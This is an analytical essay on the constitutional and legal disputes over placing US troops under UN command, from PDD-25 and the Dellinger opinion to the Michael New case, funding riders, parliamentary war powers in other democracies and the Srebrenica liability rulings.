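The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in 2000 that a presidential directive has the same legal effect as an executive order. It stays in force after the President who issued it leaves office, until a successor chooses to change it. The main practical difference is that executive orders normally appear in the Federal Register, while a directive can be kept secret.

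### Critics on both sides

Conservative activists attacked PDD-25 within days as an unconstitutional transfer of power to the UN. They argued that the difference between command and operational control was a play on words, since soldiers would still take orders from a foreigner who answered to the Security Council. They also objected to the directive's secrecy and to the President's assumption that he could decide these matters without Congress.

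The complaint about wordplay is weak, since a commander who can neither punish a soldier nor send him to another country does not have full command. The other two complaints are stronger. The administration had withheld its plan to loosen section 7 while asking the public to trust its account of the policy. It also intended to consult Congress "wherever possible" rather than ask its permission.

Supporters of the UN thought Clinton had retreated too far. One disappointed official had told the Post in August 1993 that without advance commitments the UN would be "rounding up a posse" for every crisis. Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the UN, admitted privately to army officers that keeping national control over decisions caused "serious command and control problems" in a UN force. If every state kept the rights that PDD-25 reserved for the United States, a UN commander would be in roughly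 Bir's position.

This criticism was harsher because Clinton signed the directive in the fourth week of the genocide in Rwanda. American diplomats used its new tests of clear aims and available means to argue for a smaller and slower UN reinforcement there. The tests applied to American votes in the Security Council as well as American deployments, so they could hold back other countries' troops. The officials who applied the tests are more to blame than the text, which lists the human consequences of inaction among the factors to consider and makes no single factor decisive.

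### The 2015 memorandum and the position in 2026

President Obama revised the policy on 28 September 2015, when the UN had more than 100,000 uniformed personnel in 16 missions and none of the military units were American. The White House's *Memorandum on United States Support to United Nations Peace Operations* (2015) is more favourable to the UN than PDD-25. Obama told departments to "strongly consider" offering personnel where Americans had special skills, where their help could substantially improve a mission and where American operations elsewhere would not be harmed.

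Obama kept Clinton's position on command almost word for word. The President does not give up command but may place forces under a foreign commander's operational control when that serves American security. PDD-25 "remains in effect to the extent it does not conflict" with his memorandum. He did not repeat the rule that a larger American role makes a UN commander less likely, but nothing he wrote contradicts it, so it presumably survived.

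Neither document has an expiry date, and as of late 2026 no later President is known to have revoked either, but a revocation could be classified, as PDD-25 once was. Whether they remain in force has mattered little in practice, because the United States has offered the UN only a few individual officers in recent years.

A President could replace both documents with new instructions that allowed or forbade placing an American brigade under a UN general. Opponents of UN command who wanted a rule that would outlast a presidency needed a statute, and in 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress set out to pass one.

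## Congress against the President over UN command, 1995–2026

The House of Representatives passed H.R. 7, the National Security Revitalization Act, on 16 February 1995, six weeks after the new Republican majority took its seats. The bill, which restricted UN command of US troops, came from the Contract with America, the programme on which Republicans had campaigned the previous autumn. It never got out of committee in the Senate.

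Congress next put similar restrictions into H.R. 1530, the bill that authorised military programmes and pay for 1996. Presidents find such bills hard to refuse, but Clinton vetoed this one on 28 December 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of his several reasons was that the restrictions infringed his authority as Commander in Chief. A dispute over missile defence probably mattered more. Congress left the restrictions out of its next version, which Clinton signed in February 1996, but the constitutional question remained unresolved.

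### What H.R. 3308 would have required

Supporters of a ban tried again that spring with H.R. 3308, and the White House asked government lawyers whether the bill was constitutional. The Department of Justice's reply, *Placing of United States Armed Forces Under United Nations Operational or Tactical Control* (1996), sets out the bill's terms.

The bill barred the Defense Department from spending money on the activities of any American unit under the UN's operational or tactical control. A unit was under UN control if the person directing it was acting for the UN in a peacekeeping or similar operation and the senior military commander of the whole UN force was not an American officer on active duty. The ban would therefore not have covered an American company taking orders from a Swedish colonel if an active-duty American general commanded the whole force.

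Task Force Ranger's losses in Somalia in 1993 had turned many members of Congress against UN command, but the bill's definition would not have covered that unit because it answered to American headquarters. The definition would have covered the supply troops who served there under General Bir.

The ban did not apply to NATO operations, the existing missions in Macedonia and Croatia, or any case Congress specifically authorised. The President could also waive it by certifying to Congress, 15 days in advance, that UN control was in the interests of national security. In an emergency, he could certify this up to 48 hours after the UN took control.

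With each certificate he had to send a report on eleven subjects. Several were basic facts about the mission, such as its purpose, size, monthly cost and exit plan. He also had to assess whether other countries' troops could protect the Americans, a natural concern after Mogadishu. The report had to cover how far American officers could report separately to their own superiors and hold off obeying illegal orders, and how far the United States could withdraw its troops at any time. Clinton had already adopted such safeguards in PDD-25, so the bill would have made him account to Congress, mission by mission, for his own policy. He also had to report how far the soldiers would have to wear UN insignia, which an army medic had recently refused to do.

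H.R. 3308 never became law, but the legal opinion on it has lasted much longer than the bill.

### The opinion of 8 May 1996

Walter Dellinger, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, advised that H.R. 3308 was unconstitutional. He wrote that there was "no room to doubt" that the Commander in Chief Clause lets the President alone choose who exercises operational and tactical control over American forces. He cited an 1850 decision in which the Supreme Court said that the President may use the forces in the way he thinks most effective, and similar advice that Robert Jackson gave as Attorney General in 1941.

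Dellinger accepted that Congress can make general rules for the armed forces, but argued that those rules may not stop the President from picking a particular person for a particular military task. He cited an example from 1956, when a selection board had not recommended a Marine officer for promotion to temporary brigadier general. The Acting Attorney General advised President Eisenhower that he could appoint the officer regardless of the promotion statute.

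Dellinger argued that if a President decides a UN mission would work best under a foreign general, that is a military judgement Congress may not overrule. He thought it was also a diplomatic judgement, because a mission's success can depend on its commander's nationality or on whether people see it as the UN's operation or one country's. A President who must always insist on an American commander has much less to bargain with when governments negotiate over who will lead.

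H.R. 3308 only cut off money and did not directly forbid the President to do anything. Dellinger replied that Congress may refuse to pay for something, but may not use a condition on funds to take away a power it could not take away directly. He cited two Supreme Court cases on spending acts, one from 1872 that stopped Congress from undercutting the President's pardons and one from 1946 that stopped it from using its control of money to punish named officials.

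The waiver did not change Dellinger's conclusion. He reasoned that Congress may not impose conditions, even easy ones, on a power that belongs to the President alone. He added in a footnote that a President who thought UN control advisable would necessarily think it in the interests of national security, and so could always sign the certificate.

This footnote weakens Dellinger's case. If the President could always sign, the bill left the choice with him and required only a report and, outside emergencies, a 15-day wait. Presidents already report to Congress within 48 hours under the War Powers Resolution when they send troops into hostilities. Dellinger's objection to the waiver works only if Congress has no say at all in who commands American troops, so his whole argument depends on that starting premise.

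### The case for Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies and to make rules for governing and regulating them. Senators relied on both powers in 1945, but Dellinger acknowledged them only briefly. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's description of the President as the country's "first General and Admiral" and stopped mid-sentence. Hamilton went on to contrast the President with the British king, who could also declare war and raise and regulate fleets and armies. Hamilton wrote that those powers would belong to the legislature under the Constitution.

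Dellinger's example from 1956 does not fully support him either. In the passage he quoted, the Acting Attorney General accepted that Congress may define "the general class of individuals" from which the President must choose. H.R. 3308 arguably did so by requiring the President to choose an American officer on active duty or explain his choice. Dellinger could answer that a rule excluding all foreigners goes too far when a UN force may need a foreign commander. But that argument concerns how far Congress may restrict the choice, whereas he had claimed that the choice was the President's alone.

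Congress has also passed laws on military command before. In 1867 it required President Andrew Johnson to send his military orders through General Ulysses Grant. That is a poor precedent, because Congress was in a political fight with Johnson and impeached him the next year. The Byrd amendment of 1993 is a better one, because Clinton signed its rule on American commanders in Somalia with only a narrow reservation.

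Dellinger's argument about money assumed that the United States could otherwise lawfully join the UN operation, so he did not deny that Congress might keep the country out of it. It would be odd if Congress could bar Americans from serving in a UN mission but could not let them serve on condition that an American led it. The cases of 1872 and 1946 do not resolve this difficulty, because in both Congress had broken a limit the Court found elsewhere in the Constitution. In 1872 it was the President's pardon power, and in 1946 it was the ban on punishing people by statute. The dispute over H.R. 3308 is about whether any such limit protects the President's choice of a UN commander.

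Dellinger is most persuasive when he argues that Congress cannot run a battle. If Congress could decide who leads a battalion on a particular night, nobody would really be in command. But H.R. 3308 let the President act first in an emergency, and Dellinger makes a much weaker case that Congress cannot set a rule in advance about whose orders Americans may serve under.

The Supreme Court made the stronger claim harder to defend in 2006. In Hamdan v. Rumsfeld, it held that President Bush's military tribunals were unlawful because they departed from Congress's rules for military justice. The Court added that the President could not disregard limits Congress had properly set under its own war powers. The case was about trials, so it does not settle who may choose commanders.

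Executive lawyers have not changed their position. John Yoo, a deputy in Dellinger's old office, dealt with the powers of Congress in a footnote to his *Constitutional Issues Raised by Commerce, Justice and State Appropriations Bill* (2001). He did not see how a limit on UN command could count as raising armies or making rules for them, but he gave no reasons. A rule about whose orders soldiers must follow looks very much like a rule for governing them. Yoo also went further than Dellinger, writing that Congress has no power to stop a President who has decided to deploy troops as part of a UN operation. The Department of Justice still had the 1996 opinion on its website in March 2026, and no court is known to have ruled on the opinion's central claim.

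### May a President lend command to a foreigner at all?

Dellinger's starting point could also limit the President. If command belongs to the President so completely that Congress cannot restrict it, perhaps he cannot give any of it to a foreigner either. James Houck, a Navy lawyer, asked in a 1993 article whether the Commander in Chief Clause could be reconciled with Article 43 of the UN Charter. In 1994, Allison Hayward and Michael Glennon, who had argued in 1991 that the President needed a vote in Congress to fight Iraq, asked more broadly whether a President can delegate his power as Commander in Chief to the UN.

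The objection is partly about accountability. American voters can remove a President, and a President can dismiss an American general, but neither can dismiss a Turkish general who works for the UN. The objection also has a basis in the Constitution's Appointments Clause, under which the President appoints officers of the United States with the Senate's consent, though Congress can let the President or certain other officials appoint lesser officers alone. The Supreme Court has held since 1976 that people who exercise significant authority under federal law are generally officers. A foreign commander who sends American infantry into danger seems to exercise significant authority without the Senate's consent.

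Dellinger answered the Appointments Clause objection in a footnote. He wrote that the clause does not apply to foreign commanders because they carry out "specific military functions" at the President's request but do not hold federal office. A critic could say that this reasoning makes the clause easy to avoid, since a President could give any job to someone without an office.

Military law supports Dellinger's position better than his own arguments did. The offence of disobeying an order covers a lawful order "issued by a member of the armed forces", which on the natural reading means the American forces. If a UN commander tells an American platoon to guard a bridge, the soldiers' legal duty under that provision comes from the American officer who passes the order on. That officer has an American appointment, and the President can tell him to stop obeying the UN commander. The UN commander's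 authority therefore depends from day to day on American officers who answer to the President.

The objection to foreign command is stronger against an Article 43 agreement that took away the right to recall troops. The President could not then end the foreign commander's authority at will, so it would be hard to believe that he had only lent it.

The opinion's main precedent for foreign command is from the First World War. In the spring of 1918, with German armies breaking through in France, President Wilson agreed to place American forces under the French general Ferdinand Foch. General John Pershing, the American commander, went to Foch's headquarters and offered him everything he had, saying "use them as you wish".

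During the First World War, the British and French wanted to use newly arrived Americans as replacements in their own units, but the Congressional Research Service records that Pershing successfully refused. About two million Americans came under the overall coordination of the French general Ferdinand Foch, mostly in large units with American commanders, although some divisions served under French and British corps commanders when the fighting required it. The Allies also agreed in April 1918 that each national commander would keep tactical direction of his own army and could appeal to his government if he thought Foch's instructions endangered it. The American rules for UN service in 1994 were fairly similar.

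Wilson's decision to put American troops under Foch is good evidence that a President may lend control of them to a foreigner, but poor evidence for Dellinger's claim against Congress. Congress had declared war on Germany in 1917 and had not forbidden Wilson to put the army under a foreign general, so nobody had to decide what would happen if it did. Foch was also an ally's general in a shared war and did not answer to an international organisation. Critics of the UN can fairly say that this matters for trust, but it is harder to see why it should matter under the Appointments Clause.

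### Specialist New and the blue cap

According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody challenged the President's constitutional authority to place American troops under foreign commanders until 1996, when Michael New, a 22-year-old army medic, did so.

In the summer of 1995 New learned that his battalion would go to Macedonia that November with a UN force meant to stop the Yugoslav wars from spreading. American troops had been patrolling Macedonia's border since 1993 under a Scandinavian commander. New worried that wearing UN insignia would shift his allegiance from the United States to the UN. His superiors told him to study the UN's history and put his position in writing, and he replied that he did not understand the legal basis of the order. His father publicised the case on the internet, and several members of Congress took an interest.

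The battalion commander ordered his soldiers to appear on 10 October in their normal uniforms with a blue UN patch on the shoulder and a blue UN cap. New handed in his uniforms for alteration but turned up in uniform without the patch or cap. Two hours later the commander gave him a second chance, and he refused again. A court-martial convicted him in January 1996 of disobeying a lawful order and gave him a bad-conduct discharge.

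Michael New spent the next decade appealing. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld his conviction in *United States v. Michael G. New* (2001), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October. Shortly before his court-martial, New had also sued in a civilian court, which dismissed the case because he had not yet finished with the military courts. He went back after they ruled, and lost for the last time before the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) in *United States ex rel. Michael G. New v. Donald H. Rumsfeld* (2006).

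| New's argument | What the courts did with it |
|---|---|
| The order broke Army uniform regulations | Rejected it: commanders may alter the uniform for safety, and New offered no evidence that safety was not the reason |
| The patch and cap were gifts from a foreign state, which the Constitution forbids without Congress's consent | Rejected it as very weak |
| The military jury, not the judge, should have decided whether the order was lawful | Rejected it: lawfulness is a question for the judge |
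| Clinton wrongly called the mission non-combatant, so it needed Congress's approval under section 6 of the UN Participation Act | Did not decide it |
| UN control of American troops violated the Commander in Chief Clause, the Appointments Clause and the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude | Did not decide it |

The military courts held that New had to wear the cap. They did not decide the last two arguments because they treated the legality of the deployment as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the President and Congress. The case therefore did not settle whether UN command is constitutional, although it is sometimes cited as a ruling that it is.

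The argument about the Participation Act was probably his best. Clinton had relied on section 7, which covers only non-combatants, and an infantry battalion patrolling a border is hard to describe that way. The government could reply that the soldiers were there to watch and deter, not to fight. No court examined the mission's mandate and orders, as it would have needed to do to choose between those descriptions.

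Judge Andrew Effron argued in a concurring opinion that a court-martial was the wrong place to challenge the legality of a deployment. If soldiers could do so by disobeying orders, he reasoned, military juries during the Korean War could have reached different verdicts on the same order, and the government could not have appealed an acquittal. New could complain to his superiors or to members of Congress, and he had done so. Effron also noted that Congress had from time to time regulated "command and control arrangements", though not in a way that helped New. Unlike Dellinger, he did not suggest that Congress lacked the power to do so.

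The D.C. Circuit gave New's claims even less review, because a civilian court will overturn a court-martial only for a fundamental defect. It found no such defect in the military courts' use of the political question doctrine. But it tied this finding to the needs of military discipline and said that the doctrine's use here "might be highly contestable in another context". It also noted that courts had ruled on the Appointments Clause and the Thirteenth Amendment in other military cases.

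It is hard to say who could bring a stronger case than New's. A soldier who disobeys will get the same ruling he did. Members of Congress have fared little better. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by several of them over the air war in Kosovo because they lacked standing. Largely because of these barriers to suing, the dispute over UN command has stayed between Congress and the President.

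### The limits in force in 2026

Congress eventually passed a restriction on UN command as a rider, or funding condition, which attracted less attention than H.R. 7 had. From 1996 it attached the rider to the annual bill that then funded the State Department. Under the 2002 version, which Yoo quotes, none of the bill's money could go to a UN peacekeeping mission that placed American troups under a foreigner's command or operational control unless the President's military advisers had recommended American involvement and the President had sent their recommendation to Congress.

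The State Department pays the American share of UN peacekeeping costs, so the rider put the UN's budget at risk but did not affect the soldiers' pay. If a President had lent a battalion without the recommendation, the Pentagon could still have fed and supplied it while the State Department withheld its contribution to the mission. The rider was also loosely drafted. Read literally, it stopped the money only if both steps were missing, so the generals' advice to the President might have been enough to release it. Yoo read the rider as requiring both steps but called it unconstitutional under either reading, because it made the President's choice depend on his subordinates' advice.

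Presidents signed the funding bills anyway but said they would apply the rider in line with their constitutional powers. Barack Obama did this in March 2009, so presidents of both parties have objected. Such a rider lapses with its funding act unless Congress repeats it, and its force in any year depends on that year's text.

The American Servicemembers' Protection Act of 2002 is a permanent limit, which Congress passed that August, a month after the treaty creating the International Criminal Court took effect, to protect Americans from prosecution by a court that the United States had not joined. American forces may not take part in a peacekeeping or enforcement operation that the Security Council has authorised since 1 July 2002 unless the President first certifies to Congress that they are protected from the Court or that the national interest justifies taking part. They count as protected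 if the Council has permanently exempted them from the Court's jurisdiction, or if the countries where they will serve are outside the Court or have agreed not to hand them over. The President may rely on the national interest only if he cannot certify that they are protected.

A determined President can always send the troops on the national-interest ground. The Act also applies whatever the commander's nationality, so it does not address objections to foreign generals. Its form closely resembles the waiver in H.R. 3308 that Dellinger thought unconstitutional, but it requires the President to certify fewer things. Obama signed certificates for the UN missions in South Sudan in 2012 and Mali in 2014, and there is no sign that doing so hampered him as Commander in Chief.

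Recently, members of Congress have put more effort into cutting UN funding than into regulating UN commanders. In a 2026 floor speech published by GovInfo, a supporter of a new House funding bill said the bill cut assessed contributions to the UN by $1.8 billion and gave nothing to the regular budget. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would bar the use of American defence equipment and services in support of any UN mission that included personnel from a foreign adversary. The amendment would apply to several large missions if China counts as a foreign adversary. Submission to the committee does not guarantee a vote.

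The most sweeping proposal is to leave the UN. Representative Ron Paul of Texas sponsored bills to do so for years, and his 2001 version would also have barred funds for any American service member in a UN peacekeeping force. Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced the current bill, the U.S. Senate's *DEFUND Act of 2025* (2025), in February of that year. It would repeal the whole UN Participation Act, order the President to end American membership, and bar the United States from any UN peacekeeping operation. In a summary, Lee's office describes the UN as a poor use of American resources.

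Repealing the Participation Act alone would not clearly make it harder for a President to place troops under UN command. The President would lose section 7, his clearest statutory authority for lending soldiers to the UN. But Congress would also lose section 6, which gives it a vote on any Article 43 agreement and contains the proviso about larger forces. A President who claimed constitutional power to lend troops would then have one less statute to reconcile with that claim. Lee's separate ban on peacekeeping closes most of this gap, although it would not cover a coalition that the Security Council authorised but the UN did not run. A President who accepted Yoo's view would also regard the ban as unconstitutional.

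Neither house seems close to voting on the DEFUND Act. In July 2026, the legislation-tracking website Modern Action listed the Senate bill as still with the Foreign Relations Committee. The House version was with the Foreign Affairs Committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *DEFUND Act of 2025*. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

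## Since 2000: parliamentary approval compared, and states held liable in court

Congress has never managed to make its consent a general condition for putting American troops under a UN commander. In roughly a third of the world's democracies, parliament can veto a deployment abroad regardless of who commands it. Political scientists began counting these veto powers systematically after 2000. In the same period, European courts began deciding who is liable for wrongs committed by soldiers serving under a UN mandate.

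### Counting the vetoes

*Parliamentary War Powers Around the World, 1989–2004. A New Dataset* (Wagner, Peters and Glahn, 2010) records, for each year, whether parliament could stop a deployment before the troops left in each of 49 democracies. It includes states that scored at least 9 on a scale of democracy from −10 to 10, except the few without an army. Its 616 entries are based on constitutions, statutes and political practice. Parliament had a veto for at least part of the period in 21 of the 49 states. The share of states with a veto in any one year ranged from 30 to 38 per cent.

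A yes-or-no code requires some awkward choices. Ireland was coded as "yes" even though its government can send 12 soldiers without a vote, and so was Austria, where a committee of 32 members decides for the whole house. Australia and Poland were coded as "no" because their parliaments could declare war, which hardly any state does now, but could not veto other deployments. Germany before the Constitutional Court's 1994 ruling, and Italy throughout, were coded as inconclusive.

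The code can overstate or understate parliament's control over troops serving under UN command. Swedish law lets the government send traditional peacekeepers without asking the Riksdag. Wagner et al. treat this as a minor exception, but traditional peacekeeping is a large part of what the UN asks for. Hungary counts as having weak parliamentary control because its government can join NATO and EU missions alone, but its general rule of consent would still seem to cover a battalion lent to the UN. Norway counts as having no veto despite the clause in its constitution on transferring forces to foreign powers, presumably because a state that keeps full command of its forces has not transferred them.

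The rules rarely changed. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia gave up their parliamentary vetoes while preparing to join NATO, and only Cyprus gained one. Governments mostly obeyed the rules. Wagner and colleagues found one obvious violation, in 2004, when Chile sent troops to Haiti without the parliamentary approval its law required. That count seems a little low, since Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that the AWACS flights over Turkey in 2003 had violated the Bundestag's rights.

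They saw no trend towards stronger parliaments, while the review *Parliaments in Peace and Security Policy* reports that parliaments in many democracies have become more involved since the 1990s. Both can be true, because governments often hold votes that no law requires. *Parliamentary Deployment Vote Database Version 2* (Ostermann, Böller and colleagues, 2019) records 514 votes on deployments. *Parliamentarizing war* (Lagassé and Massie, 2023) describes later data on 21 countries from 1990 to 2019, in which the number of votes rose during the 1990s and then levelled off. Most of these votes took place in Europe and only 4 per cent in North America.

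Canada shows that a government can hold a parliamentary vote on a deployment even when the law doesn't require one. Its government may deploy the armed forces without consulting parliament, yet between 1950 and 2019 it put 15 of 59 deployments to a vote. Lagassé and Massie tested four explanations and found that votes were more likely when conservatives governed and when the mission involved combat or the risk of it. Whether the government had a majority made almost no difference.

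### Fewer deployments or slower ones

One way to test a parliamentary veto is to see whether states that have one fight less. Dieterich, Hummel and Marschall, in *Parliamentary War Powers*, graded 25 European parliaments on five levels, from comprehensive powers to negligible ones, and linked stronger powers to less involvement in the 2003 Iraq war. Wagner later made a wider comparison, which Mello and Peters (2018) summarise in *Parliaments in security policy*, of whether NATO members and their partner countries had joined five operations. States with weak parliaments were more likely to join some of them, but the pattern did not hold for the American campaign in Afghanistan or, contrary to the earlier finding, for Iraq.

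Wagner argues that a parliamentary veto does little to restrain a government when an operation looks like a test of loyalty to the alliance. This fits Denmark, where parliament had a veto and most people opposed the Iraq war, but parliament approved Danish participation.

Even a consistent pattern would be hard to interpret because, as Mello and Peters point out, states with a parliamentary veto often also have constitutional limits on force and a political culture averse to using it. Germany has all of these, and even without a Bundestag veto in 2002, it would very probably have stayed out of Iraq. The ideal test would be a state that changed its rule while everything else stayed the same. The four Eastern European states that dropped their vetoes come closest, but they did so while joining NATO, which gave their governments new reasons to send troops.

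*External Threat and Democratic Institutions*, a study based on the same 49 democracies, links the lack of a parliamentary veto to external threats and to the British tradition of leaving war to the Crown. A state that expects to fight may therefore choose not to give its parliament a veto, and its readiness to fight would then explain both the lack of a veto and the deployments.

*National restrictions in multinational military operations* distinguishes parliamentary votes, which stop a mission only if enough members want to stop it, from legal bans on combat, which apply whoever has the majority. It distinguishes both from restrictions on what soldiers may do once they arrive. Since most governments can find a majority, the effect of a voting rule may lie in what they concede to get it. A study of Denmark, the Netherlands and Israel in Mello and Peters's collection found that opposition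 parties traded their support for concessions on quite different subjects. German ministers have sometimes put pressure on the Bundestag by promising troops to an international force before asking for its approval, so that members had to consent or cause embarrassment.

The best evidence on UN operations concerns speed. Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman (2021), in *Only as fast as its troop contributors*, studied 28 UN missions set up between 1991 and 2015. They divided each national contribution into units of 100 soldiers and measured how many months passed between the Council's decision to create the mission and each unit's arrival. They adjusted for factors such as distance, military spending, contingent size and the violence of the conflict.

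Where the law required parliament's approval, the median wait was about six months, compared with four where it did not. The difference is statistically significant without a few extreme cases, but only marginally so with all 1,968 units included. The procedure itself can be slow. Before the Dutch parliament agreed to join the UN mission in Mali, it heard the head of the mission, the force commander and a senior official from UN headquarters.

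Lundgren and colleagues could not measure refusals, because the UN keeps its discussions of troop pledges confidential and their data include only soldiers who eventually arrived. A battalion that a parliament blocked, or that a minister never offered because he expected to lose the vote, would be missing from the sample. Most other studies concern wars led by the United States or NATO. *Democratic contributions to peacekeeping* examines the 2006 enlargement of the UN force in Lebanon, chosen partly because it was one of the few recent UN operations to depend on troops from established Western democracies. So approval rules probably delay UN deployments, but nobody has shown that they reduce them.

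### Britain and France

The permanent members of the Security Council vote on every mandate, and their approval rules are generally looser than those of the small states that have traditionally supplied peacekeepers.

In Britain the government deploys troops under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name without needing a statute. The United Nations Act 1946 therefore has no equivalent of the section on troops (section 6) in the American act passed a few months earlier. It only lets ministers make orders to carry out measures that the Security Council decides on under Article 41, which means sanctions. British judges have supervised the sanctions quite closely. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down orders that froze the assets of terrorism suspects, because the general words of the 1946 Act did not let ministers override basic rights. No comparable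 ruling limits the deployment of troops.

The Commons has gained some political control over deployments. Tony Blair let it vote before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in August 2013 it defeated David Cameron's proposal to strike Syria by 285 votes to 272. Lagassé and Massie describe a convention since then that the Commons must approve major combat deployments, but it is looser in practice. Theresa May did not seek approval before ordering strikes on Syrian government targets in April 2018, nor did Rishi Sunak before ordering strikes in Yemen in January 2024. The convention seems not to cover UN service at all. In 2020 the government sent about 300 soldiers to the UN mission in Mali without a Commons vote.

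*Written evidence from Professor Philippe Lagassé*, submitted to the British Parliament, sets out the advantages of keeping the prerogative. One is that a government that can act without parliamentary approval can meet its alliance and treaty commitments with greater certainty. The same would be true of an Article 43 agreement. Under a 2010 act, ministers would have to lay the agreement before Parliament, and the Commons could block ratification by voting against it. Once the agreement was in force, ministers could answer the Security Council's calls without a further vote.

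Under Article 35 of the French constitution, as revised in 2008, the government must tell parliament about an intervention abroad within three days of its start. Parliament may debate the intervention at that stage but not vote on it. The government needs parliament's authorisation to extend an operation beyond four months. Parliament first gave this in September 2008, for Afghanistan, a month after ten French soldiers died in an ambush there. In January 2009 it approved several other operations together, including the French contingent in the UN force in Lebanon, where French soldiers had first served in 1978.

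A parliamentary vote after four months is a much weaker check than a vote before deployment. Wagner and colleagues counted only the power to veto a deployment in advance, because recalling troops already in the field does military, strategic and reputational damage, so members may leave them there even if they would have refused to send them. France also requires only one authorisation, which can last for years.

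### Russia and China

On paper, Russia has a stricter rule than either. Its constitution lets the Federation Council, the upper house, decide whether the armed forces may operate abroad. A federal law of June 1995 applies this requirement to peacekeeping. The President can send individual service members on his own authority, but needs the chamber's consent to send a military unit.

Russia's Federation Council has not constrained the use of force abroad. It unanimously approved the use of force in Ukraine in March 2014, in Syria in September 2015 and again just before the full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Wagner and colleagues' coding would have classed Russia with Germany based on the legal text alone, which is a good reason for their decision to exclude non-democracies.

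China's constitution gives the National People's Congress the power to decide on war and peace and puts the armed forces under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. No published rule requires the congress to approve a peacekeeping contingent. The army has had trial regulations on UN peacekeeping since May 2012. According to official summaries, they cover training, management, and the despatch and recall of units, so they are closer to an internal manual than to the Irish or Japanese statutes.

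In 2015 Xi Jinping promised the UN a standby force of 8,000 troops, one of the largest such pledges any state has made, and China finished registering it in 2017. China kept the right to refuse each request, so it has not accepted anything like the obligation in Article 43 of the UN Charter. The pledge is therefore weak evidence that states commit more troops when they don't need parliamentary approval.

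Suppose the Council asked each of its permanent members for 800 infantry to serve under a UN commander for a year. China could send them on an order from the commission, and Britain on a decision by ministers. France could send them at once but would need a parliamentary vote to keep them there after four months. The Russian President would first ask for approval from a chamber that has not refused him. The American President would face the dispute over section 6. If any of them refused, the most likely reason would be that its government did not want to send troops.

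### The conditions on the Gaza force

On 17 November 2025 the Security Council authorised a stabilisation force for Gaza, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution lets participating states use "all necessary measures" under a unified command acceptable to the Board of Peace, a body chaired by President Trump. Because the UN does not direct the force, a contributor's rules on mandates and parliamentary approval apply, but its rules on UN command do not.

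The resolution's tasks include disarming Gaza's armed groups, which troubled possible contributors more than any voting procedure did. That November, an Azerbaijani official told Reuters that his country would send no troops unless the fighting stopped completely, and that parliament would have to approve. Pakistan's foreign minister said his government was willing to send troops but would not help disarm Hamas.

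In February 2026 the force's American commander said that Indonesia, Morocco, Kazakhstan, Kosovo and Albania had promised troops. Indonesia offered by far the most, up to 8,000. Under a 1999 law, its President decides on peacekeeping contingents "with regard to" the opinion of the lower house, so the President must consider that opinion but need not follow it. Albania's constitution is much stricter and allows troops to go abroad only under a law passed by a majority of all members of the Assembly.

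Indonesia's formal rules let its President act almost alone, but his government set political limits. It announced that its soldiers would neither fight nor disarm anyone, and that it would bring them home if the mission departed from those terms. Some other states could not have waived their conditions, such as the Swiss ban on combat and Japan's five conditions, because they are statutory. Ireland, by contrast, had the UN resolution that its triple lock requires.

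A commander in Gaza could thus receive several thousand soldiers, few of whom are allowed to carry out the hardest part of his mandate. A count of parliamentary vetoes would not show this restriction, because a government can impose it without consulting parliament.

### Srebrenica in the Dutch courts

All these rules apply before the troops leave. The Dutch battalion at Srebrenica produced the leading judgments on what a state owes afterwards.

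In July 1995 the Dutch battalion was serving in the UN force in Bosnia and guarding Srebrenica, which the Security Council had declared a safe area. Bosnian Serb forces took the town on 11 July and over the following days murdered some 8,000 men and boys. About 5,000 people had taken refuge in the battalion's compound at Potočari, outside the town. On 12 and 13 July the soldiers had them leave, and the Bosnian Serbs separated the men from the women and children at the gate.

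Relatives of people killed at Srebrenica sued the Netherlands, and some also sued the UN. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the UN had immunity from Dutch courts, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted that ruling the next year. That left the state as the only defendant that could be sued in Dutch courts and could pay damages. The state argued that it had placed its battalion at the UN's disposal and that the UN alone was responsible for the battalion's conduct.

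The Supreme Court rejected this defence on 6 September 2013, in cases about three men whom Bosnian Serb forces killed after they left the battalion's compound. Two were the younger brother and the father of Hasan Nuhanović, a UN interpreter. The battalion let Hasan stay because of his job but made his brother leave, and their father, who had permission to stay, went with the brother. The third man, Rizo Mustafić, was the battalion's electrician and carried a UN pass that entitled him to stay, but a Dutch soldier wrongly told him to go.

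The judges asked who had effective control, a test they took from the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for drafting rules of international law. The UN normally has effective control over a battalion carrying out its mandate. But after Srebrenica fell, there was no safe area left to guard, and Dutch generals and ministers joined the UN in deciding how to evacuate the battalion and the refugees. The Dutch government therefore had effective control over the evacuation.

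In the 2013 judgment, the judges also said that a government that lends troops can have effective control without overriding the UN's chain of command or issuing orders of its own. They accepted that a state and the UN can both be responsible for the same act. Because they found the Netherlands responsible, they did not need to decide whether the UN was too.

A much larger case followed, brought by the Mothers of Srebrenica, a foundation representing about 6,000 relatives. It argued that the state was liable for the fall of the town as well as the evacuation. On 19 July 2019 the Supreme Court held that the UN was responsible for everything the battalion did before 11 p.m. on 11 July 1995, when the Dutch government became involved in decisions about the evacuation. This included giving up the battalion's observation posts. The state had full command throughout, but that alone did not make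 it responsible for what its soldiers did under UN orders.

The judges then found only one wrongful act after 11 p.m. The soldiers had not given the about 350 men inside the compound the choice of staying, which they should have done even though the Serbs might have come in for them. The Court of Appeal had estimated a 30 per cent chance that these men would have survived if given that choice. The Supreme Court lowered this to 10 per cent, so the state owed their families a tenth of their losses.

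The 10 per cent is the judges' estimate of the chance of survival that the men lost when they were not allowed to choose. It is not the Dutch share of a responsibility divided with the UN, so the UN does not owe the other 90 per cent, and its immunity would prevent the widow from collecting it anyway. In the 2013 cases the judges made no such reduction because they thought those three men would have lived if they had stayed.

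In April 1994 Belgian peacekeepers left a school in Kigali where about 2,000 people had sheltered from the Rwandan genocide, and militias killed most of them. In 2010 a Brussels court held Belgium responsible for the decision to leave, but the appeal court reversed this in 2018 and attributed the decision to the UN.

### Behrami and Al-Jedda

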